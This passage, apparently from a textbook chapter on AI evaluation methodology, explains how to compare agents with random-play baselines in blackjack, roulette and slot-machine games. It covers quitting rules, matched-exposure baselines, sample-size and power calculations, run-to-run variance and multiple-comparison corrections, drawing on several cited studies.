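Whether an agent does better or worse than random play can depend on which random policy it is compared with. For example, *Optimization and Regularization Under Arbitrary Objectives* (Lakhani and Pienaar, 2025) simulated 10,000 nights of blackjack, with 1,000 hands each. A player who picked at random from all legal moves lost an average of 41.9% of the money staked, while one who picked at random only between hitting (taking another card) and standing (stopping) lost 29.6%. An agent with an expected loss of 35% would be better than the first player and worse than the second.

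### What the evaluator has to specify

An evaluator defining a random policy has to specify which moves are legal, how large the stakes are and whether the player may quit. The evaluator also needs a rule for invalid moves, which a random policy never makes but an agent might.

The gap between the two blackjack players comes from their different sets of legal moves. One only hits or stands, while the purely random player can also, when it has two cards, double the stake, split a pair, or surrender, which ends the hand and forfeits half the stake. If it picks evenly among these moves, it surrenders about a quarter of its hands, however good they are. Each surrender loses 0.5 units, while the player who only hits or stands loses about 0.3 units on an average hand. Surrendering therefore accounts for about 5 of the 12 percentage points of the gap, and most of the rest probably comes from doubling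 the stake on poor hands.

Rules sometimes force a player's move, as in the bluffing card game Coup, where a player with ten or more coins must take one particular action. *CoupVisor* (Huynh, 2026) describes an advice program for the game that discards illegal moves before scoring the rest. A random baseline must also discard illegal moves, because otherwise it is playing a different game from the agent.

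Random stakes barely change the loss per unit wagered, as the theorem on betting rules would suggest. Lakhani and Pienaar also simulated players who followed basic strategy but bet a random 1 to 10 units each time. These players lost 0.69% of the money staked, compared with 0.67% for players with equal stakes, a difference too small to distinguish from luck even after 10,000 nights. If the random stakes average 5.5 units, however, the player loses about 38 units a night instead of 7, so an evaluator who compares only final balances would mistake larger stakes for worse play.

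The option to quit can matter even more. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on ten psychology experiments in a web browser and compared them with a program that pressed a random valid key on each trial. The program could not leave early and completed all 100 of its sessions. The language models could declare an experiment finished, and they did so too soon in 191 of 400 sessions.

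One of them, Alibaba's Qwen3, averaged 26.4 points out of 100, below the random program's 31.3. But more than half of the random program's points came from finishing the experiments. Qwen3 averaged 48.3 in the 41 sessions that it continued long enough to give usable data on its behavior. Those sessions cover only seven of the ten experiments, so the two averages are not strictly comparable, but stopping early was clearly a large part of why Qwen3 scored below random.

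Invalid moves also need a rule, because the game program may not be able to read a language model's reply. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) ran a tournament of twelve language models on 50 computer-generated betting games and replaced each unreadable reply with a random legal move. Under this rule, a model that never gave a readable reply would play exactly like the random policy. If unreadable replies forfeited the game instead, the same model would finish far below random play, even though it had made no bad decisions about the game.

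Such replacements affected at most 0.33% of any model's moves in the tournament, which is too few to matter when the differences between players are large. They could matter in a game with a small edge. If a blackjack player follows basic strategy but plays one hand in 300 at random, the expected loss rises from 0.67% to about 0.81%, an increase of a fifth.

### How much room there is above and below random play

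In some games, no policy can do worse on average than random play per unit wagered. The slot machine from the earlier table has a house edge of 10% on every bet, so every policy has the same expected loss per unit. If an agent seems to lose more than 10% of what it wagers on this machine, the cause is luck or an accounting error.

In roulette, the choice of bet matters a little. Suppose a random policy picks red, black or the five-number bet with equal probability. Its average house edge is (5.26% + 5.26% + 7.89%)/3, or 6.14%. An agent can improve on that by 0.9 percentage points if it avoids the five-number bet, or do 1.8 points worse if it always makes it. But an American table has well over a hundred different bets, and all except the five-number bet have an edge of 5.26%. A random policy that picks evenly among all of them is therefore almost as good as any policy can be, and an agent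 can differ much from it only by doing worse.

In blackjack, the choices after the deal matter much more, and there is a great deal of room on both sides.

| Game and random policy | Random policy's loss | Smallest possible expected loss | A very bad policy's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine, any policy | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Roulette: red, black or five-number bet | 6.14% | 5.26% | 7.89% |
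| Blackjack: hit or stand | 29.6% | about 0.7% without card counting | nearly 90%, by hitting until the hand goes over 21 |

Human blackjack players are all near the top of this range. In *Blackjack Win Percentage*, a chapter written for casino executives, Zender calculates the casino's edge against a player who copies the dealer by hitting on 16 or less and standing on 17 or more. Player and dealer each go over 21 in about 28% of hands, so both would go over in about 28% of 28%, or 8%, of hands. The player loses these hands because the player's turn comes first. The bonus for an ace with a ten-valued card gives back about 2.5 percentage points, which leaves an edge of 5.5%. Lakhani and Pienaar simulated two versions of this policy and found losses of 5.3% and 5.0%.

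Zender also quotes an estimate for the worst player in the world by Peter Griffin, who wrote *The Theory of Blackjack*. This player always takes insurance (a poor side bet), never doubles, splits the wrong pairs, and always makes the wrong choice between hitting and standing on totals from 12 to 16. Griffin thought it unlikely that anyone who was not "deliberately destructive" would give the house an edge of more than 15%. Random hitting and standing gives the house about twice that edge. Even a very bad human player will not hit a total of 20, but the random player does so half the time and then busts unless the next card is an ace.

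Over a night of 1,000 hands, the percentage loss has a standard deviation of 3.0 to 3.6 points, so a single night is enough to distinguish random play from basic strategy, but not basic strategy from copying the dealer. A player who copies the dealer would do better than one using basic strategy on about one night in six, even though the expected loss from copying the dealer is eight times as large. A random baseline therefore makes it easy to tell whether a blackjack player does better than random, but hardly any human player's results would leave that in doubt.

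### Quitting rules on a slot machine

How an agent compares with a random policy on the slot machine depends almost entirely on when each quits. In one test that researchers have given to language models, a player starts with $100 and bets $10 at a time. Each bet returns $30 with probability 0.3, or $9 on average, so the player loses $1 per bet on average.

Suppose first that the random policy chooses between betting and quitting with equal probability before every round. It makes at least one bet with probability 1/2, at least two with probability 1/4, and so on. The expected number of bets is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so this policy loses $1 on average. In half of all episodes it quits immediately and loses nothing.

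If the random policy can't quit and has no upper target, it eventually loses all $100 with probability one, because the average bet loses money. By the theorem on betting rules, it wagers an average of $1,000 in total, or 100 bets.

Other quitting rules give results between these two. Let q be the probability of quitting before each bet, and let r be the probability that the player's balance ever falls $10 below its present level before the player quits. For the balance to fall by $10, the player must bet and then either lose at once or win $20 and later fall by $10 three times, so

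r = (1 − q) × (0.7 + 0.3 × r³).

Starting from $100, the player goes broke only by falling $10 ten times, which has probability r¹⁰. The player otherwise quits, with probability 1 − r¹⁰. Since each decision leads to a bet with probability 1 − q and to quitting with probability q, there are on average (1 − q)/q bets for every time a player quits. Therefore

expected number of bets = (1 − r¹⁰) × (1 − q)/q.

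| Chance of quitting before each bet | Chance of going broke | Average number of bets | Average total wagered | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (never bets) | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 50% | 0.003% | 1.0 | $10 | $1.00 |
| 10% | 4.9% | 8.6 | $86 | $8.60 |
| 1% | 53% | 46.5 | $465 | $46.50 |
| 0 (never quits) | 100% | 100 | $1,000 | $100.00 |

An agent that makes 20 bets on average has an expected loss of $20, which is $19 worse than the random policy that quits half the time and $80 better than the one that never quits. The agent loses 10% of what it wagers, as does every policy in the table that bets, so whether it scores better or worse than chance depends only on the quitting rule that the evaluator gave the baseline.

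An evaluator may set that rule without noticing. If the program offers two options, betting $10 and quitting, a policy that chooses evenly between them quits half the time. If the program instead offers ten stakes from $10 to $100, plus quitting, a policy that chooses evenly quits on its first decision in only one episode out of eleven. Its expected wager on that decision rises from $5 to $50, and its expected loss from 50 cents to $5.

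### Separating the choice of bets from the amount of betting

A *matched-exposure baseline* is a random policy given the same stakes and number of rounds as the agent. The evaluator records each stake in the agent's episode, then has the random policy bet the same amounts on new rounds, choosing only what to bet on. For the agent with 20 slot-machine bets, the baseline would also make 20 bets of $10. Both would have an expected loss of $20, correctly indicating that the agent chose its bets no better or worse than chance.

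The baseline has to play every round the agent plays, even if it runs out of money. A player with $100 who loses the first ten of twenty $10 bets has nothing left for the other ten. A baseline that stops there will wager less than the agent, so the evaluator should let its running total go below zero. When the edge is known, the evaluator doesn't need to simulate the baseline, because its expected loss is the edge times the total amount the agent wagered.

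Loss per unit wagered makes a similar correction with less work. Let the agent's expected total wagered be W and its expected loss per unit be e, and let V and f be the same quantities for the random policy. The difference between their expected losses splits into two parts:

eW − fV = (e − f) × W + f × (W − V).

An agent's shortfall against a random policy has two parts. The first measures how well the agent chose its bets and equals its shortfall against a matched-exposure baseline, which bets as much as the agent did. The second measures how much more the agent bet than the random policy did.

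Suppose an agent playing American roulette makes 100 one-unit bets, all on the five-number bet, while the random policy makes 20 one-unit bets spread evenly over red, black and the five-number bet. The agent's expected loss is 7.89 units and the random policy's is 1.23. Of the 6.67-unit difference, 1.75 units come from the agent's poor choice of bets and 4.91 from making 80 more of them. The agent's expected loss is more than six times that of random play, but that ratio alone doesn't show which fault mattered more.

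Matching the baseline's exposure to the agent's can also hide a mistake. On the slot machine, the main mistake an agent can make is to keep playing, and a baseline that places the same number of bets repeats it. The evaluator should therefore also report the result of a policy that does nothing. Here that policy loses $0, and it is the best possible policy because every bet has a negative expected value. Compared with doing nothing, the agent's expected loss of $20 is avoidable, even though its loss per unit is no worse than chance.

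In other games, doing nothing is impossible or is not the best choice, so the evaluator also needs the best possible policy as a reference. In a blackjack test with a fixed number of hands and fresh cards each time, the best policy is to play optimally at the minimum stake. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated exact best responses in five of their betting games, where each model faced an opponent that followed a fixed program. They scored the models on a scale from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best. When the models could read the opponent's program, the top three scored between 0.98 and 1.02 (a score can exceed 1 by luck), while Meta's Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.53. These scores show how much each model could improve, which a comparison with random play alone would not.

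Researchers don't always test the random baseline under the same conditions as the agents. In one CogArena experiment, a game about combining elements to discover new ones, the random program made 80 attempts, while the language models could make up to 200. Fernandez and colleagues describe the random score as a reference at a smaller budget, not a matched comparison. In the arena for Eurogames (strategy board games), by contrast, Zhang and colleagues gave the random player, a simple rule-based player and a tree-search program the same starting positions, seats and opponents, so differences among the three cannot come from one having faced easier opponents.

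A ranking against random play holds only for the measure of success used, so that measure matters as well as the amount of play. Huynh compared several policies for playing Coup, one of them random, under two definitions of reward. When the reward was for short-term gains, a program that imitated recorded moves did much better than one trained to maximize the reward. When the reward was for moves made by the eventual winner, the reward-maximizing program beat every other policy.

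### Is random play too weak to be informative?

One objection to random baselines is that almost any sensible policy beats them, and results from the Eurogame arena support this. A player's score there is the percentage of opponents it outranks, so the random player's 0.8% means it finished ahead of only one of the 120 language-model opponents it faced. The simple rule-based player scored 10.0%, still far below the tree-search program's 44.6%. All twelve language-model agents in the main tournament scored at least 16.0%, so testing whether they beat random play would not have distinguished between them.

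Tree search is a more useful reference because seven of the twelve agents scored above it and five below. The comparison is approximate because the reference players took part in separate matches. Tree search's strength also varied greatly between games, from 0% in Wingspan to 83.3% in Brass: Birmingham, so using it as the only reference would set a trivial standard in some games and a demanding one in others.

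The blackjack simulations also support the objection. Lakhani and Pienaar trained ten small neural networks to play, each on a single night of 1,000 hands. On new nights, the networks lost between 5.5% and 16.5%. All ten did far better than either random policy, but none did as well as copying the dealer. The best of them had lost only 0.15% on its training night, which suggests that the training had fitted the luck of that night as well as the game. Comparing the networks only with random play would not have revealed either problem.

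Random play is still useful for checking the test itself. A random player has no skill, so if it passes a measure of skill, the measure must be faulty. CogArena scores whether an agent's data contain patterns that psychologists reliably find in people, such as cooperating with a partner who has just cooperated. When Fernandez and colleagues ran their random program through an early version, it passed several measures too easily. One tested only whether the agent ever cooperated, which a random player will do sooner or later. The replacement requires the agent to cooperate more than half the time after its partner has cooperated. Another measure was meant to detect a preference for elements that can be combined in many ways, but random play produced the same pattern mechanically, so the researchers dropped that measure.

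They also made two other measures stricter and repeated the random runs. In the released version, the random program passes each measure in fewer than half of its sessions. It still scores an average of 0.184 out of 1 for these patterns, because it passes some tests by luck and a result in the right direction earns half credit even when it is not statistically significant. An agent that scored 0.184 would therefore have shown no skill, although a reader who did not know the random score might think it had modest ability.

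Videnov (2026) describes a larger error that the random baseline helped expose in KALEI, a platform that builds psychological profiles of language models from their play in gambling games. Early versions of the paper reported that people and every tested model shared a "blind spot" in handling dilemmas, because all of them scored exactly 15.0. While preparing a new release, Videnov noticed that the random player had the same score. The scoring program contained a placeholder that returned 0.15 whatever the player did.

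Identical scores for every model were suspicious, but a weakness the models shared could have caused them. A random player would not share that weakness, so its matching score pointed to a fault in the scoring program. Videnov retracted the claim within three hours and wrote a working scorer, which gave the ten ranked models scores between 43.6 and 88.3. The random baseline could help reveal this fault without being precise, but it needs some precision when KALEI compares the models' overall scores, which run from 50.4 to 58.1, with a random score of 38.3 from only two runs.

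Comparing an agent with random play can also reveal a consistent mistake in its decisions. In CogArena's foraging experiment, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to keep harvesting a patch that is running out or make the effort to move to a new one. All four of the main language models scored below random play, averaging 24.9 to 30.2 against its 32.6. These gaps are small next to the variation between sessions, and for the model closest to random play the gap could easily be luck. The models' decisions are more convincing evidence of a mistake. They stayed 96% of the time, so they made the optimal choice less often than random play did and earned less reward. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 77.7 in its only session, so language models can do well in this experiment.

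### Random play as a unit of scale

Random play can also help compare results from games with different stakes. The 50 betting games of Shadarevian and colleagues all pay out in chips, but many more chips change hands on a typical deal in some games than in others. A gain of one chip per deal is therefore a much larger advantage in a game with small swings than in one with large swings.

Across all 50 games, the best model finished 3.3 chips per deal ahead of the worst. In the eight games that the researchers rated hardest, the gap was 5.6 chips, or 1.7 times as large. This could mean that differences in skill matter more in hard games, or only that more chips are won and lost in them. To separate the two explanations, the researchers measured the standard deviation of random players' payoffs in each game and divided the models' results in that game by it. This reduced the ratio to 1.35,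 with a 95% range of 1.23 to 1.50, so the larger swings in payoff accounted for about half of the extra gap.

The random players' betting habits affect this calculation, but their average score does not, so it doesn't matter that they are weak. Random players who raise often will produce larger swings than those who seldom raise, so the size of the unit depends on how often they raise. The researchers also used random play to screen the games before the tournament. They rejected any game in which random players needed more than ten moves each on average, or in which one seat won more than 65% of the decided deals, since such an imbalance would favor whoever sat there.

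An evaluator can also use random play as the zero point of a scale on which the best possible policy scores 100%. This makes different games look comparable, but the evaluator must again decide which random policy to use. In blackjack, Griffin's worst human player, who loses 15%, would score about 50% if zero stands for random hitting and standing, and 65% if it stands for a random choice among all legal moves. Someone who copies the dealer would score 84% or 89%. Because the zero point is so low, nearly all human players score in the top half of the scale, and the difference between an average player and an expert, which matters a lot to a casino, shrinks to about five points.

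## How many episodes show that an agent is worse than chance

Suppose an AI agent stakes one unit on red 1,000 times at American roulette and loses 110 units. The expected loss is 52.6 units and the standard deviation is 31.6, so the agent lost 1.8 standard deviations more than expected. Bets on red and black have the same expected loss, so this agent cannot be worse than a player who picks between them at random, and the extra loss is bad luck. In most games the evaluator doesn't know in advance whether the agent can be worse than random, and needs a rule for deciding when a loss is too large to blame on luck.

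The usual rule starts from the *null hypothesis* that the agent's expected score is no lower than the random policy's. A *one-sided test* rejects this hypothesis only if the agent's average is far enough below the baseline. The evaluator sets this threshold by choosing a *false-alarm rate*, the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis for an agent that is exactly as good as chance. Most researchers choose 5%. A normally distributed result falls more than 1.645 standard errors below its expected value 5% of the time. For 1,000 bets on red, that means a loss of more than 104.6 units, so the agent that lost 110 units would be a false alarm.

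Hannum and Cabot give a two-sided range for the same 1,000 bets, because a casino manager worries about unusual results in either direction. About 95% of players finish between a profit of 10.5 units and a loss of 115.8, so the agent's loss falls inside the range. The one-sided test detects poor play more easily, but the evaluator has to choose the direction before seeing the results. An evaluator who would report either "better than chance" or "worse than chance" can raise a false alarm in either direction, and should require about 1.96 standard errors instead of 1.645.

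### The sample-size formula

A test with a low false-alarm rate is still of little use if it misses most of the agents that are worse than chance. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists, and researchers often aim for 80%.

Suppose the evaluator knows the random policy's expected score exactly. Let d be the gap between that score and the agent's lower expected score, and let σ be the standard deviation of the agent's score in one episode. After n episodes, the agent's average has a standard error of σ/√n, and the test rejects the null hypothesis if the average is more than 1.645 × σ/√n below the baseline. The agent's average scatters around a point d below the baseline. For 80% of averages to fall beyond the threshold, that point must lie 0.842 standard errors past it. Therefore

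d = (1.645 + 0.842) × σ/√n, which gives n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × σ²/d² = 6.18 × (σ/d)².

If the baseline is a policy that never bets, d is the house edge and the formula becomes 6.18 × N0. For a bet on red, N0 is 360 spins, so it takes about 2,200 spins to show that an agent betting on red does worse than the baseline.

The number of episodes needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the agent's average score and chance, so an agent with half the gap needs four times as many episodes. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculated sample sizes for AI agents that forecast real events. They score each agent by how much smaller its squared errors are than those of the betting market's probabilities. Detecting an average advantage of 0.02 takes about 350 forecasts, and detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes roughly four times as many.

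### Measuring the baseline

If the evaluator has to estimate the random policy's score by running it, luck affects both averages. With n episodes for the agent and m for the random policy, the variance of the difference is σ²/n + σ₀²/m, where σ₀ is the random policy's standard deviation. If both have the same standard deviation and play n episodes, the variance is 2σ²/n. For the same precision as before, the agent then needs twice as many episodes and the random policy needs just as many as the agent, so the total is four times as large.

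There is rarely a good reason to run the agent and the random policy for the same number of episodes. An episode with a language model can cost money and take minutes, while a computer can run a random policy thousands of times at almost no cost. With ten times as many random episodes as agent episodes, the agent needs only 10% more episodes than it would if the random policy's average score were known exactly. With a hundred times as many, it needs 1% more. The evaluator should keep simulating the random policy until its standard error is negligible compared with the agent's.

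Too few random episodes limit the comparison. The gambling platform KALEI took its random score from two runs, and with so few, the test cannot reliably detect a gap between the agent and random play smaller than about 1.8 standard deviations, however many episodes the agent plays.

If the house edge is known, calculating the baseline from it avoids the noise of measuring it with a random policy. That noise can differ greatly between random policies with the same expected loss. In roulette, betting on random single numbers gives a much noisier baseline than betting on red or black at random.

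### Two worked cases

The five-number bet wins 6 units with probability 5/38 and loses 1 unit otherwise. Its variance is 7² × 5/38 × 33/38 = 5.60, so its standard deviation is 2.37 units. Its edge of 7.89% exceeds the usual 5.26% by 1/38 of a unit. An agent that always makes this bet therefore needs

6.18 × 5.60 × 38² = about 50,000 spins

before the evaluator has an 80% chance of showing that it is worse than a random red-or-black policy. That is 500 episodes of 100 spins. If the evaluator measured the baseline by playing red or black equally often, each side would need about 59,000 spins, which is less than double because bets on red vary so much less. With random single numbers as the baseline, each side would need about 346,000. (An evaluator who looked at the bets themselves would notice the fault within a few spins.)

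A difference from chance can be much easier to detect in blackjack, because basic strategy loses 28.9 percentage points less of the money staked than random hitting and standing. With a standard deviation of 1.13 units per hand, the formula shows that it takes 6.18 × (1.13/0.289)², or about 94, hands to establish that a player using basic strategy is better than chance. The table includes other comparisons from earlier sections, all against an exactly known baseline.

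| What the evaluator wants to show | Gap (points per unit staked) | Standard deviation of one round (units) | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack: basic strategy beats random hitting and standing | 28.9 | 1.13 | 94 |
| Slot machine with a 10% edge: betting is worse than not betting | 10 | 1.37 | 1,170 |
| Roulette: red is worse than not betting | 5.26 | 1.00 | 2,200 |
| Blackjack: basic strategy beats copying the dealer | 4.6 | 1.13 | 3,700 |
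| Blackjack: an expert beats an average player | 1.5 | 1.13 | 35,000 |
| Roulette: the five-number bet is worse than the others | 2.63 | 2.37 | 50,000 |

The formula also works for wins and losses. A game that a player wins about half the time has a standard deviation of about 0.5. In the UNO test described earlier, the best language model was 3.14 percentage points ahead of random play. Detecting a gap of that size reliably takes about 1,570 games.

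### What 5, 10 or 50 episodes can detect

An evaluator with a fixed budget can turn the formula round and ask how large a gap the test can detect:

d = 2.487 × σ/√n.

With five episodes, the smallest gap that the test detects 80% of the time is about 1.1 standard deviations of an episode's score. With ten it is about 0.8, and with fifty about 0.35.

The first two figures are too optimistic because they assume that the evaluator knows σ. Most evaluators estimate σ from the same few episodes, and by chance the estimate is sometimes much too small, which makes an ordinary average look extreme. With five episodes, a threshold of 1.645 estimated standard errors gives a false-alarm rate of nearly 9%. The *t-test* corrects for this by raising the threshold to 2.13 estimated standard errors for five episodes and 1.83 for ten, which makes real differences harder to detect.

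| Episodes | Smallest detectable gap, σ known | σ estimated | σ estimated, baseline played equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.11 σ | 1.36 σ | 1.72 σ |
| 10 | 0.79 σ | 0.85 σ | 1.16 σ |
| 50 | 0.35 σ | 0.36 σ | 0.50 σ |
| 500 | 0.11 σ | 0.11 σ | 0.16 σ |

The correction makes little difference in large samples. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), a study of language models that rewrite the software around them, calculates how many independent series of rewrites are needed to detect an improvement of 3 points. The simple formula gives 124, and the corrected one gives 126.

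Five episodes of 100 spins would be nearly useless for showing that an agent that always makes the five-number bet is worse than chance. Its score has a standard deviation of 23.7 units per episode, so the test can reliably detect only gaps of about 26 units or more, while the real gap is 2.6 units. The test's power is about 8%, barely above its false-alarm rate.

Such a test flags an agent only if its average loss is at least 17.4 units larger than expected, so any gap that the evaluator reports is at least 6.6 times the real one. Some of the flagged agents may also be no worse than chance. Suppose that half of all tested agents have this fault and the other half are exactly as good as chance. The test flags 8% of the first group and 5% of the second, so about 38% of its "worse than chance" verdicts are wrong. If the test had 80% power, only about 6% would be wrong.

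### How much AI agents vary between runs

The formula requires a value for σ, and for many tasks nobody has measured it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured it for agents that repair software. They tested three language models, each with two *scaffolds* (programs that let a model run commands and edit files) and two settings for the randomness of the model's output. Each of the twelve combinations attempted the same 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

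Between runs, the share of tasks solved had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the combination. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Researchers often report a single run, so an apparent improvement of 2 or 3 points may be luck.

Setting the randomness to zero did not help, although in theory it makes a model repeat itself exactly. Small numerical differences in the computation remain and can grow. In one pair of runs, the outputs matched for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then differed slightly in wording. One run then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

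Bjarnason and colleagues use a two-sided test and run both agents equally often, which changes the multiplier from 6.18 to 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)², or 15.7. With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36. A one-sided test would need 7 and 28 runs. Raising the power of the two-sided test from 80% to 95% increases the 9 runs to 15.

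The smallest sample sizes from the formula are sound only if someone has already measured the standard deviation in other runs, as Bjarnason and colleagues did. For a difference of 5 points, the formula gives only two runs of each agent. If the evaluator has to estimate the standard deviation from those four runs, a two-sided t-test will detect the difference only about 45% of the time.

The number of runs needed also depends on the comparison. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) repeated one coding task many times and found that about 21 runs of each version are enough to detect an upgrade of the underlying model. Telling apart different coding agents that use the same model takes roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. All the agents improved on the starting code by far more than they differed from each other.

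### Repeated runs on the same task

The formula counts independent episodes, but two runs on the same task are usually not independent. An agent that fails a hard task once will probably fail it again, so the second run adds less information than a run on a new task.

Let ρ be the correlation between two of an agent's results on the same task. The average of m results on that task has variance

(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

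so the m runs are worth only m/(1 + (m − 1) × ρ) runs on different tasks. If ρ is 0, they are worth m runs, and if ρ is 1, they are worth one.

*UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) is a benchmark that gives an agent a simulated physical, biological or other system. The agent has to buy experiments and work out equations that predict the system's behavior. Four language models each tried the same systems three times. The correlation between a model's results on the same system was 0.66 for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, 0.69 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 0.55 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.45 for GPT 6 Astra. For DeepSeek, three runs on one system therefore give about as much information as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.66), or about 1.3, runs on different systems. However many times DeepSeek repeated a system, the runs would give no more information than 1/0.66, or about 1.5, runs on different systems.

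For the same number of runs, new tasks are therefore usually more informative than repeats. Ji and colleagues compared one run on each of 80 systems with three runs on each of 27. The repeated design estimates the share of systems solved with 1.4 to 2.0 times as much variance, even if the evaluator cares only about the 20 subject areas already in the benchmark. Repeats would also have helped little in the study of self-rewriting models. With 27 series of rewrites, the smallest improvement it could detect was 6.4 to 6.7 points. Under a rough assumption about the noise in each measurement, unlimited repeat measurements of the same 27 series would lower this only to about 5.9.

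Repeated runs are still useful for answering questions about one fixed set of tasks. The standard deviation of 1.5 points in the software tests describes repeated runs on the same 500 tasks. One combination with that standard deviation solved 34.4% of the tasks. If each of its runs used 500 newly chosen tasks of the same kind, its score would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, because some sets of tasks would be easier than others. An evaluator who wants to generalize beyond the original 500 tasks needs the larger figure.

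Rounds within an episode can also provide less information if they are correlated. Flat bets on red are independent, so an episode of 100 spins counts as 100 rounds. A language model, however, may choose a plan at the start of an episode and follow it throughout. Suppose a blackjack agent uses basic strategy in half its episodes and hits or stands at random in the other half. After five episodes of 100 hands, an evaluator who treats all 500 hands as independent will calculate a standard error of about 5 points for the average loss. The true standard error is about 8 points, because the result depends heavily on how many of the five episodes used random play. The correlation between two hands in the same episode is less than 0.02, but with 100 hands per episode it multiplies the variance of the average loss by 2.7. The evaluator can avoid this error by averaging the loss within each episode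 and treating the five averages as the data.

### Skewed payoffs

Rare large prizes can make the formula greatly underestimate the number of episodes needed. The slot machine described earlier has a jackpot of 100,000 times the stake. If an evaluator takes the standard deviation from a trial run without a jackpot, the formula gives 48,000 pulls to detect a shortfall of 5 percentage points in the machine's payback, but the true standard deviation gives 28 million.

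After 48,000 pulls, there is a 95% chance that the jackpot still hasn't come up. If it hasn't, the evaluator will almost certainly report a shortfall that doesn't exist, so the false-alarm rate is close to 95% instead of the planned 5%.

Judging the agent by the spread of the random policy's results can be just as misleading. Over 100 spins, a random red-or-black policy loses more than 21.7 units about 5% of the time. An agent that bets on a single number has the same expected loss, but it loses at least 28 units when its number comes up twice or less, which happens in 51% of episodes. The random policy's threshold would therefore make this agent seem worse than chance about half the time, so the standard error has to reflect the spread of the agent's own results.

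Error bars based on the normal curve can be unreliable in small samples, even for simple success-or-failure results. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations with known success rates. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, is why averages of many results approximately follow the normal curve.) With 100 results per evaluation, 95% error bars based on the normal curve contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. With very few results, the error bars can vanish. If an agent wins all 20 of its games, the observed standard deviation is zero, as if its success rate were certain to be 100%.

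Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal curve works well for thousands of results. For small samples, they recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian calculation, which starts by treating all success rates as equally likely and updates those probabilities with the results. After 20 wins in 20 games, both methods give a 95% range from 84% to 100%.

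A gambler using the doubling system wins one unit or loses 127 in each session, so breaking even requires winning 99.2% of sessions. After 20 wins in a row, the Wilson interval for the win rate is 84% to 100%, which corresponds to an average result between a loss of 19.6 units and a profit of one unit per session. So 20 sessions don't show whether the system makes money, even when the sizes of the wins and losses are known.

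When the odds are known, the evaluator can use simulation instead of the normal curve, replaying the agent's betting rule on fresh spins many times and counting how often the result is at least as extreme as the one observed. Ethier and Stefanello did this with a million simulated visits to test Norman Leigh's story of a winning roulette team. An earlier critic, Kendall, had simulated 1.5 billion spins and confirmed that the system loses money on average, but he had simulated only 30 separate days of play, too few to show how likely a rare winning streak is. To estimate the probability of an unusual episode, the evaluator has to simulate many whole episodes, even when there are already enough spins to make the average precise.

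### Many comparisons and one lucky roulette player

A false-alarm rate of 5% applies to a single test. If an evaluator tests 20 agents that are all exactly as good as chance, and their results are independent, the probability that at least one seems worse than chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The probability of a false alarm also rises when the evaluator tests one agent on 20 games or tries 20 ways of scoring it.

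The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each is allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, so the threshold rises from 1.645 to 2.81 standard errors. Keeping 80% power then takes about 2.2 times as many episodes. The increase is smaller with fewer tests. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026), a study of social simulations driven by a language model, calculates that detecting a difference of 0.9 standard deviations with three measures takes 16 matched pairs of simulations. A single measure would have needed 12.

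Studies that make many comparisons often run few episodes for each. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on simple video games, with 25 episodes for each model and game. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini's wins rose from 0 to 2 out of 25 in one game, and from 0 to 1 in another, when the game's description included coordinates. Neither change was statistically significant. If the coordinates made no difference, both wins in the first game would fall among the episodes with coordinates about a quarter of the time. A significant result in a one-sided test at 5% would have required five wins against none.

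In another experiment, six models received a record of earlier moves in six games, which makes 36 comparisons. No effect of the record remained significant after correction for multiple tests. This is surprising in one case, where Llama-3.2-90b won 13 of 25 episodes with the record and none without it. If all the episodes were independent, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 34,000 times, which would easily remain significant after the correction. But the 25 episodes were five repeats on each of five levels, so they may provide only as much information as far fewer independent episodes, and whether the gap is significant depends on how the analysis grouped them.

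Ranking models raises the same problem, because nine models give 36 pairs to compare. GPT 6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems in the benchmark by Ji and colleagues, and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise about 1.3% of the time. This is significant at the 5% level in a single test, but not after a Bonferroni correction for all 36 pairs. However, the order of the two models hardly ever changed when the researchers drew new samples from the benchmark's subject areas, which is further evidence for that order.

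A European online casino once asked Robert Hannum, co-author of *Casino Math*, to decide whether a winning roulette player was lucky or cheating. According to *DU professor says poker is about skill, not luck*, a profile of Hannum in the newspaper Westword, the player had almost exactly broken even over his first 1,600 rounds. He then placed more and larger bets, including one of 100,000 euros on a single spin. After 3,200 rounds he was ahead by nearly 1.5 million euros.

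Hannum first checked the results of the spins and found them as random as those of an honest wheel. He then calculated how likely the player's own pattern of bets was to produce such a profit. He needed the bet sizes as well as the number of rounds, because a few very large bets accounted for most of the chance variation in the result. The profit was equal to only 15 net wins at 100,000 euros each. Hannum put the odds against such a profit at 80 to 1 and told the casino not to worry.

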